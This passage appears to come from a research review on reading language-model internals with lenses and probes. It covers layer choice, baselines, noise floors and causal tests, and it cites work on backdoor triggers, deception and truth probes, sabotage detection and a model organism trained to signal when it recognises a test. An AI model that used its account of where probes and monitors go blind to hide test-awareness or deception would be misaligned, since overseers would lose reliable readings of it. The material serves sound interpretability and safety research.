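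None of the three numbers appeared in the readout in roughly the first third of the model. A swap there could not easily show whether they were also absent from the activations, because the lens's directions in those layers have collapsed into a small part of the residual stream. The swap might fail only because the direction was wrong.

### Content that the model uses and the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each intermediate concept without using a lens. They averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder.

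The lens part made up only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers prevented that swap from changing the lens part at later layers. So for two-step questions, the model seems to rely mostly on the part the lens can read, though only once the concept has formed.

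In other tasks, the model uses information without storing it in a form the lens can read. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with short lines, it breaks each line at about the right width, which requires some record of the line's length. Across eleven passages, almost no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how many characters one passage had, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. This result does not depend on the early layers, but it makes a blank readout there weaker evidence that the model isn't using the information.

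### Which explanation the results favor

Ordinary patching cannot distinguish a coordinate mismatch from a lens that fails far from the output, because it neither moves a vector to a different layer nor replaces the later layers. Patchscopes with the same source and target layer avoid both problems, so any information they still miss is probably absent from the vector. In Vicuna 13B, this suggests that names have not yet formed in about the first five layers. Many lenses begin to work only well after those layers.

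Late formation is also the best explanation for facts and inferences that need several steps, since the model uses the intermediate concept before the answer. But late formation cannot explain why earlier layers fail to use a name that can be decoded from late vectors with the unembedding. That failure suggests that early and late layers use different coordinates, although the success of back-patching suggests that they share some directions. None of these experiments isolates the errors that a lens accumulates across layers.

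The first third of a large model remains the hardest case. The directions that Gurnee and colleagues built by averaging over different clues could help, because the averaging removes most of the original wording. Swapping "Mars" for "Venus" along such a direction, one layer and one position at a time, would show where the model starts to use the planet itself. The R-lens ablations were too coarse to show this because they removed a concept from half the layers at once. A swap that worked at layer 3 would be strong evidence that the concept was already there. If swaps failed until layer 30, the model might still have stored the planet earlier in a form that changes with the clue. Testing for that would require a second direction built from a single kind of clue.

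## Why readouts also change in the last layers

Readouts from the last layers are easy to understand, but they show little except the next token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top-ranked token became "edly", the rest of the word. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout at "ook" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and finally to "edly".

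### The switch to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues place this change at about layer 92 on their scale of 0 to 100. Several properties of the Jacobian lens's readouts change together there, as they do at about layer 38.

| Property of the readout | Layers 0 to 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
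| Top word persists at nearby positions | About as often as chance | Much more often than chance | Falls back toward chance |
| A few tokens score far above the rest | No | Yes | Less so |
| Top word matches the logit lens's | Almost never | Rarely, then more often | Nearly always |

Persistence falls because a topic such as citrus fruit can last for many positions, while each position has its own next token. The switch from topic to next token also fits the last of the four stages that Lad and colleagues propose, in which the final layers narrow down the next-token candidates.

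The figure of 92 is approximate. The 25 sampled layers are about 4 points apart, so only two of them come after the boundary. Gurnee and colleagues note that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

Smaller models seem to switch earlier. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) applied the logit lens to a sample text in Gemma 2 2B. Layers 0 to 6 mostly decoded to the input token and layers 21 to 26 to the next token, so the switch came about four fifths of the way through. The final phase that Lombardo and colleagues identified in their eight models begins at about the same depth on average. It takes up nearly the same number of layers in shallow and deep models, so it is a smaller share of the deeper ones.

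If that holds more widely, a percentage measured in one model may not apply to another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies Sonnet 4.5's range of 38 to 92 percent of depth to a different model, which gives layers 24 to 58 of the 63 it can read. Fixing the range in advance prevents researchers from choosing the layers that give the best result, but the range may include layers that already show the next token or leave out some that still show concepts.

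### What the agreement between lenses shows

In the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens use nearly the same direction for each token and almost always give the same top word. The lenses have to agree after the last layer, because there the logit lens gives the model's actual output, the tuned lens has nothing to correct, and the Jacobian from that layer to itself is the identity matrix. Their agreement therefore doesn't count as three independent confirmations.

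The agreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens still rules out two explanations for the disappearance of "orange". A coordinate mismatch would make the lenses disagree, because only the tuned lens can correct for it. Errors from replacing later layers should be smallest here, where few layers remain. Both lenses are therefore close to the model's real output, "edly", so the vector itself must have changed.

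The last layers can push "orange" down the ranking without erasing it. Suppose that before these layers "orange" has a score of 6, "edly" has 2, and every other token is near zero. The layers then add 15 to "edly" and 8 to each of a dozen other word endings, but don't change the contribution of "orange" to the vector. Ignoring normalization, "orange" keeps its score of 6 but falls from first place to fourteenth, and "edly" becomes about 60,000 times as probable as "orange".

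Lombardo and colleagues found such additions in the final phase, where what each layer adds to the residual stream grows up to tenfold and, in seven of the eight models, becomes concentrated in fewer directions. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda also writes that intermediate concepts are "likely still around in late layers". Tracking the size rather than the rank of the "orange" component through the last layers would show whether the model removes the concept or adds larger components alongside it.

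In either case, the model has less and less use for the concept. If it needs "orange" later in the text, attention has to retrieve it from a layer before the last, because each layer's attention can read only what earlier layers computed. The last layer's vector is used only to predict the next token, and a strong "orange" component could only interfere with that.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the next layer's MLP responds to the Jacobian lens's directions, compared with random ones. The response rises to about ten times the random level in the middle layers, then falls in the final layers, as one would expect if the last MLPs process these concepts less.

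### Whether the last layer distorts the readout

Peculiarities of the last layer, such as the sharp change in covariance that Belrose and colleagues often found there, could in principle cause the switch. Belrose and colleagues kept the real last layer as part of the lens for GPT-Neo, as nostalgebraist had, but left it out for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. They tried both for BLOOM 560M, and the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens either way, so the last layer's peculiarities can't account for all of the logit lens's errors in that model.

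Gurnee and colleagues computed the Jacobian lens for Sonnet 4.5 without the last layer, so the unembedding decodes the lens's output one layer early. They suggest that the last layer adds noise because it specializes in calibrating next-token probabilities and holds less meaning. But leaving that layer out improved the recovery of intermediate concepts only slightly.

Noise from the last layer can't explain why "orange" disappears from the readout, because the Jacobian lens leaves that layer out. Two of the sampled layers also come after layer 92, so the switch begins at least two layers before the end, too early for the last layer to cause it. If the last layer greatly changed the coordinates, applying the unembedding one layer early should give nonsense, but in Sonnet 4.5 it gives readable words.

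A change of coordinates helps explain why the next token appears suddenly. In layers before the last phase, the tuned lenses of Lombardo and colleagues recovered many final predictions that the logit lens missed. So "edly" may have been in the vector well before it reached the top of the list, and the layer where it did so does not mark where the model selected it.

### Middle layers as general-purpose representations

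Evidence that does not involve a lens also suggests that the last layers specialize. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's output as a summary of a text and tested these summaries on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 percent on average. The best layer was often about halfway through the model.

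Comparing the last layer with the best of many others exaggerates the difference, since one of the others may score highest by chance. But chance would not explain why the best layers are so often near the middle.

The last layer may also do badly because of the geometry of its vectors. Grouping and ranking texts depend on the distances between vectors, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few outlier coordinates can dominate such comparisons, especially in later layers. Repeating the tests with rescaled coordinates would show how much of the gap comes from information that the last layer lacks.

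Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to training models to predict what comes next. Their evidence comes from five image models. In the four trained with other objectives, readouts kept improving up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, learns to predict the next patch of an image, and its readouts were best in the middle layers, as in the language models.

This comparison supports the idea that late layers discard general information to make a specific prediction. But next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation. BERT is trained to fill in masked words rather than predict the next one, and its middle layers also outperform its last. BEiT, an image model trained on a similar task of filling in masked patches, instead keeps improving through its last layer.

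### A correct count and a wrong answer

In some cases, late layers seem to discard information that the model needed for its answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", divided evenly among the answers 1, 2 and 3. Most of the models did little better than chance, which was one in three. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1" regardless of the word.

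But linear probes recovered the correct count from the word's last token with more than 80 percent accuracy at most layers, on words they had not seen in training. This was true even when the model then answered incorrectly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80 percent at every layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information does not reach that position.

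To find out what happens to the rest, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model got wrong. At each step they measured the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

The gap widened mainly in the last two layers. The table gives the average increase at each component, in percentage points.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
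|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer's MLP | 4 | Negligible |
| Last layer's attention | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last layer's MLP | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the correct answer, but the gap can also widen without suppression. Suppose the lens first assigns a probability of 0.02 to "1" and 0.01 to the correct answer, "2", with the rest going to unrelated tokens. If the last layers rule out those tokens, the probabilities might rise to 0.60 and 0.30. The gap then grows from 0.01 to 0.30, even though "1" stays twice as probable as "2". Choosing only prompts that the model answers incorrectly adds to the problem, because it guarantees the gap ends up positive.

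The patching results avoid the first of these problems because they compare the answers' scores instead of their probabilities. Copying the output of a late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from a run that favored the correct count into one that did not moved the scores 10 to 15 percent in the wrong direction. This is better evidence of suppression, but it concerns only one head. Measuring the difference in scores at every layer, for both correct and incorrect answers, would show whether the same is true of the last layers in general.

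Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an early readout can favor the right answer even when the final output is wrong. Suppose a model is counting the "p"s in a word that has two. Before the last layer, "2" leads "1" by one logit, but the last layer adds three logits to "1" regardless of the word. "1" then finishes two logits ahead, which makes it about seven times as probable. The early readout was still accurate for the sum up to that point. If the word had only one "p", the same addition would favor the correct answer, and the output would overstate how well the model had counted.

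An analysis that excludes the last layers would miss an effect like this. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) omits the last two layers when it maps a model's attention, because they form the output instead of carrying out the reasoning. That is reasonable for its purpose, and its main pattern also appears when those layers are included. But a study of why a model gives wrong answers needs to include them.

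### Low at both ends for different reasons

Lenses find few abstract concepts in the early layers, many in the middle and few again at the end. The two ends may not share an explanation, such as that models hold concepts only in their middle layers, because the evidence is better at the late end. Researchers can check a lens there against the model's actual output, and the lenses pass. In the first third of the model, researchers have no such check, different lenses give different results, and a modified backward pass can turn noise into words such as "Japan".

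A measurement can also be low in both the early and last layers for different reasons. For example, the top word's persistence across positions is low in the early layers because the word is mostly noise, and in the last layers because the next token keeps changing. Next-token accuracy distinguishes the two cases, since it is near zero in the early layers and high in the last ones.

Even the number of stages depends on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared how the Jacobian lens's directions are arranged at every pair of layers and found three blocks of layers in Sonnet 4.5. *R-Lens* made the same kind of comparison in Qwen3.6-27B and found four or five blocks with the Jacobian lens and two or three with the R-lens. The two lenses differed most in the early layers, so an early boundary found with only one of them may be partly an artifact of that lens.

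Researchers could check the early layers in a similar way by starting from the input, which they also know exactly. A lens that matched each vector to the model's starting vectors would be correct before the first layer and become less reliable with depth, the reverse of a lens based on the output. Researchers could use both lenses on the same text to find the layers that neither can read. In those layers, a blank readout would be weak evidence that a concept is missing.

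## What a probing study may claim about a layer

Probes seem well suited to the early layers, because a probe learns which directions encode a property instead of assuming the ones that the unembedding reads. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and plot accuracy against depth. The curve alone does not show that the model lacks the property where accuracy is low, computes it where accuracy rises, or represents it best at the peak.

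### What a high score shows

Suppose one layer stores its content as $h$ and another stores the same content as $Rh$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix such as the quarter turn in the two-token model. Any linear probe $W$ on the first layer has an exact counterpart on the second:

$$W h = (W R^{-1})(R h)$$

A change of coordinates that makes the logit lens fail does not affect the accuracy of a linear probe trained on enough data. If probe accuracy rises between two layers, the representation must have changed by more than a rotation.

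Accuracy rises when attention brings information to the position the probe reads, or when the layers put that information into a form the probe can use. Both are real changes in the model, but the layer where they appear depends partly on the probe, and a more powerful probe will often succeed at an earlier layer. The rise can't mean that the model has gained information about the text, because everything it computes follows from the tokens it received. Given the first layer's vectors at every position, a powerful enough probe could work out "Mars" by repeating what the model does.

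A high score shows that that kind of probe can recover the property from that layer. The model may not have computed the property itself, since the probe may have done the last step. The model also may not use the property. For example, Datta and colleagues recovered letter counts from models that answered wrongly.

### Control tasks and baselines

One way to find out how much of the work a probe does is to give it a task the model cannot have learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always have label 7 and "run" label 31. A language model has no reason to represent these labels. A probe that predicts them must be recognizing each word and recalling the label it saw in training. Hewitt and Liang call the difference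 between the two scores selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it could have gotten most of its score by memorizing words.

Selectivity can change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that in ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second layer's probes were much more selective. The first layer probably makes the word itself easier to recognize, which helps a probe both to identify parts of speech and to learn the control task's random label for each word.

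Random word labels work as a baseline for properties of single words. For a property of a whole prompt, researchers can train the same probe on something simpler than a layer's vector, such as the identity of the current token, the average of the prompt's starting vectors or the prompt's length. Only the part of the layer's score above these baselines is evidence that the model has processed the text.

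*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows how much a baseline can matter. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognized a test, then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 (0.5 is chance) at the first token of the user's message, when the model had read only the system prompt and one word. But every prompt in this set begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The probe read layer 50 of 64, so word recognition can be a problem in late layers too.

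Length can mislead in the same way. *U-Space* predicts wrong answers from signs of uncertainty in a model's internal state, with an average AUROC of 0.711. The length of the model's reasoning alone gives 0.686. When *U-Space* compares only answers of similar length, the length baseline falls to 0.524, while the internal readout falls only to 0.693. A count of words expressing doubt in the reasoning also predicts errors much less well than the readout does. These two baselines make it credible that the readout detects more than the surface of the text.

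Some baselines require training a second model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* looks for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In some of the backdoored models, one method ranked the trigger first or second in the vocabulary. The researchers then trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and the trigger ranked just as high, so the method had detected the content of the training prompts rather than the backdoor.

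### A truth probe that ignores "not"

An early-layer probe can score almost perfectly without tracking the property it is named after. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on simple affirmative statements. On the negated versions of those statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

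A probe that only checks whether two names belong together would behave like this. Let $a$ be 1 if a city matches a country and 0 if it doesn't, and let $n$ be 1 if the statement contains "not".

| Statement | $a$ | $n$ | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | No |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | 0 | 1 | Yes |

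$a$ alone gives the right answer on the first two statements and the wrong answer on the last two. Even if trained on all four, a linear probe that has only $a$ and $n$ can't classify them all correctly. Its score for a statement is $w_a a + w_n n + b$. The scores of the two true statements sum to $w_a + w_n + 2b$, and so do the scores of the two false ones, so the probe can't score both true statements above both false ones. It could do so at a later layer where the model had already combined $a$ and $n$.

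Probes that succeed on negated statements in the middle layers are therefore better evidence that the model represents truth than probes with near-perfect accuracy at layer 4. The layer-4 probes may rely on something simpler, as the athlete probes in the R-lens study may have relied on surnames.

### What a failed probe rules out

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose between scripts, such as writing Hindi in Devanagari or in Latin letters. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to tell which script a sentence used. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and almost perfect in the later ones. Two measures that need no probe also suggest that the scripts become easier to separate with depth.

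But the early layers almost certainly contain this information, because the two versions of a sentence consist of different tokens. The probe probably failed for some other reason. For example, the researchers averaged each layer's vectors over the whole sentence, and early vectors are often small, which makes them hard to use for a probe trained with a penalty on large weights. In Aya-Expanse-8B, another model of the same size, the same kind of probe was accurate at most layers, and the researchers suspect overfitting. Both models receive the script in their input, so the difference between the two curves may be due more to the probe than to the information in the models.

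More powerful probes can fail too. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of truth probe, and a small neural network did worse than logistic regression, which is linear. Such a network can closely approximate a linear probe, so it must have scored lower because it was harder to train well on the available data, not because the layer held less information.

A failed probe shows only that this type of probe, trained on these examples, did not find the property. Researchers can make a failure more informative by running a positive control, which tests the same kind of probe at the same layer on a property that is certainly there, such as the script the text is written in. If the probe can't detect the script at layer 3, its failure to detect deception there is very weak evidence that the layer lacks information about deception.

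### The cost of picking the best layer

Many studies report the accuracy of their best layer. Suppose that no layer contains the property and that a researcher tests a probe at each of 32 layers on the same 200 items, half of them positive. Each layer's accuracy varies around 50 percent by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

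The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer therefore averages about 57 percent, even though no layer contains the information being probed for. Any one layer has about a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 56 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 32 does is about 4 in 5.

Real layers do not have independent errors. Neighboring vectors share most of their content, and every probe faces the same items. Suppose that the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. Each error then consists of a part common to all layers, which doesn't help any one of them to win, and a part of its own with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The average for the best layer becomes

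$$0.5 + 2.07\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Correlation between layers | Best layer, 200 items | Best layer, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 55.2% | 51.6% |
| 0.8 | 53.3% | 51.0% |

Picking the best layer overstates accuracy even when the signal is real. If the true accuracy is 80 percent at all 32 layers and the measurement errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy averages about 86 percent, and the curve's peak is due to chance. Choosing among token positions as well increases the overstatement. With 11 positions there are 352 combinations of layer and position, and the best of them would average about 60 percent with no signal at all.

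Choosing the layer on separate data removes this excess. The researcher fits the probes on training items, picks the layer with the highest accuracy on a selection set, and then measures only that layer's accuracy on test items. With no signal, the chosen layer still averages 57 percent on the selection set but 50 percent on the test items, because luck with one set of items doesn't carry over to another.

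*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gets the same protection without giving up any training data. It divides the training examples into five parts, fits probes on four and scores them on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. It then picks the layer with the highest average score out of 32, taking the earliest if there is a tie, before testing any probe on the evaluation sets.

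Choosing a probe's layer on separate data keeps a lucky choice from inflating its score, but doesn't remove confounds. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* chose each probe's layer using labels from the original model and kept that layer for the trained model. Just before the model began its reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. For comparison, the paper put 12 neutral directions through the same selection. These averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, higher than the best probe. Almost any direction will separate two groups of prompts to some extent if the groups differ in topic or format, so a score of 0.661 is poor evidence that the probe detected the model recognizing a test.

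### Where truth and deception probes work best

Published studies differ on how the accuracy of truth probes changes across layers. *DePass* (2025) found that accuracy in Llama and Qwen models improved with depth and often exceeded 90 percent in the middle-to-late layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset it tested. The studies used different statements, which may explain the difference.

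The best layer also varies within one model. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) selected layer 12, where the distance between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at layer 14 for simple statements and layer 16 for statements joined by "and" or "or". It attributes the difference to the model needing extra layers to parse the added logic. In Gemma 2 9B, the same study found that one type of probe stabilized only from layer 21, while ordinary logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer.

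Layers 12, 14 and 16 are fairly close together, so these results support a claim about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, but not about any single layer. When the signal is weak, the best layer can be almost arbitrary. The test-recognition study built four directions from different pairs of prompts, all meant to distinguish tests from real use. When the researchers scored them on the same labels at the same token position, just before the reasoning began, their best layers were 5, 14, 27 and 57 of 64. On the trained model, none of the four did much better than chance at that position.

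When a probe fails, the choice of layer is not always the main cause. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes only at layer 20. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Some of these scores may reflect quirks of the datasets, but a better layer could hardly have raised them. If a probe trained on one kind of deception misses another kind, researchers should suspect the training examples before the layer.

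### The Model Organism Lottery

Layer choice also affects interpretability methods other than probes. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have harmless quirks and tested which interpretability methods could reveal them. The quirks included mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military, favoring Italian food, and treating false claims about baking cakes as true. They used different training methods to produce several versions of each quirk. The main models had 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15.

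For the logit lens, the researchers ran both models on ordinary chat prompts, subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and decoded the difference. The score is the total probability of the quirk-related words among the top 100. The table shows four of the versions.

| Quirk | Training method | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Example conversations | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |
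| Submarines | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| False cake facts | Synthetic documents | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Italian food | Better and worse answers, within the original training | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

Szablewski and colleagues also judged each model's words against the other quirks to estimate a noise floor, the scores that could arise by chance. They report that the scores at layer 7 are at or below this floor for every model except some of the submarine models. All five submarine models in the comparison scored far higher in the last two layers.

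Six of the seven Italian food models scored higher at layer 7 than at either later layer. But the layer-7 scores for Italian food do not exceed the noise floor, so the decline with depth may be noise. Without the floor, a reader would conclude that the model represents a food preference in its middle layers and a submarine fixation in its late ones.

The noise floor can also differ between layers. The researchers tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When they judged models against the wrong quirk, they estimated a false success rate of up to 6.4 percent at layer 7, almost all from one prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines, and found no false successes at layer 14. A single floor would have been too strict for layer 14 or too lenient for layer 7.

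Steering adds the activation difference back into the model to exaggerate the quirk, and the best layer for doing this depended on the quirk. Layer 7 worked considerably better than the later layers for Italian food, but the later layers worked better for submarines. Choosing the layer by testing only one quirk would have led to a poor choice for the other.

The study compares models mainly at each one's best layer, and it acknowledges that the confidence intervals for the activation oracles do not account for this selection. The resulting error should be modest, because the best of two independent layers averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the best of three 0.85, compared with 2.07 for the best of 32.

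### Choosing layers in advance

A researcher who fixes the layer before seeing any results doesn't need to correct for choosing among layers, but the chosen layer may turn out to be a poor one. *U-Space* reads each of its three models two-thirds of the way through, at layers 40 of 60, 42 of 64 and 27 of 40. When the researchers later tried every layer, the internal part of their score varied substantially with depth and was best in the middle-to-late layers. Their choice was reasonable for these three models, but a negative result would have applied only to the layer they read.

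Using several preset layers reduces this risk. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which aims to detect sabotage and deception, trains its probes on six layers between 30 and 90 percent of the model's depth. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* averages its Jacobian-lens scores over 35 layers, a range taken from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Averaging reduces a concept's signal to a seventh if the concept is visible at only five of those 35 layers. It also doesn't remove errors that the layers share. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, replacing the logit lens with the Jacobian lens when decoding weight differences improved the target word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the word's rank after the layers were combined, because the same unrelated words scored high at many layers.

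Even when a study fixes the layers, it can still select the best result from among its other choices. The test-recognition study tried 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's words, at 11 token positions. The highest median AUROC from these combinations, 0.717, is probably somewhat too high because it was selected as the best.

Other researchers restrict their claims to layers where the readout makes sense. Gurgurov and colleagues used the logit lens to show that models pass through Latin-letter versions of words while converting between two non-Latin scripts. They analyzed only the last ten layers, because earlier readouts can be unreliable, and they treat the result as evidence of what one can decode rather than of what causes the output. The result is good evidence that the Latin forms appear in those layers, but it can't establish where they first appear, because the analysis starts where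 the lens output becomes readable.

A depth range from one model may not fit another. The last ten layers are 31 percent of Llama 3.1 8B but only 12.5 percent of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The final phase that Lombardo and colleagues identified is likewise a smaller share of deeper models. The range also depends on the readout. Layer 7 in the quirk experiments is 47 percent of the way through the model. At that depth in Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens works, but the logit lens does not yet recover intermediate concepts.

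Borrowing a range is still better than choosing one after seeing the results. The main danger is a false negative, which researchers can guard against by checking the range on the new model first. For example, they could ask the model two-step questions with known intermediate concepts, such as "Mars", and confirm that the lens finds those concepts somewhere in the range. If it doesn't, the absence of words like "fake" or "test" from the same layers is not reassuring.

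### Reading a property and changing behavior

A direction can change a model's behavior without revealing the model's internal state. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Adding it to the model's vectors increased the rate of section signs on a set of harmful requests from 5.0 to 40.8 percent. Used as a probe just before the reasoning began, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, no better than chance.

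Adding a large vector shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model's own activity along that direction was influencing its behavior beforehand. *U-Space* made models hesitate over simple questions by adding its uncertainty directions, and this evidence has the same limitation. Removing or exchanging the model's existing activity, as in activation patching, tests more directly whether the model uses the direction.

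The best layers for steering may also differ from the best ones for reading. In the test-recognition study, the direction worked best in layers 8 to 28 for increasing the number of section signs and in layers 20 to 40 for reducing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* accordingly chooses its steering layers separately from its probing layer.

Gurgurov and colleagues followed their probes with a better causal test. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied the outputs of five attention heads from a run on Devanagari text into a run on the same text in Latin letters. When they did this at every generated token, the model switched to Devanagari on all the test prompts. Copying the outputs of five random heads, or of the five lowest-ranked heads, never had this effect. The model evidently uses the outputs of the original five heads to choose a script, which probe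 accuracy could not have established.

### Rules for choosing and reporting layers

These results suggest five rules for a study that makes claims about particular layers.

1. Run a positive control at every layer, using the same kind of probe, the same token position and a similar number of examples. Where the control fails, report the layer as unreadable rather than empty.
2. Choose the layer on data that plays no part in the final test. Choose the token position, the word list and the probe's settings there too, since each of them offers another chance to pick a lucky result.
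3. Publish the whole curve, with a simple baseline and a noise floor at each layer. Readers can then see whether the best layer is part of a broad plateau or an isolated spike.
4. Before claiming that the model uses a property, remove or exchange it at that layer and measure the effect on the output. Do the same with an unrelated direction, and make the change equally large.
5. Do not claim that a property is absent because a readout is blank. State how large an effect the test could have detected. With 200 items, the 95 percent margin of error around chance is about 7 percentage points, so a weak signal could easily go unnoticed.

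Suppose a study trains a linear probe to distinguish tests from real use, and the probe's accuracy first rises above chance at layer 20. An overstated summary would be: "The model does not know that it is in a test until layer 20, where it works this out and adjusts its behavior."

If the study had followed the first three rules but not intervened in the model, it could claim: "From layer 20 onward, but not before, a linear probe at the last token distinguished tests from real use better than a word-based baseline on held-out prompts. The same kind of probe identified the prompt's language at every layer. Earlier layers may represent the difference between tests and real use in a form this probe cannot detect. We did not test whether the model uses this information."
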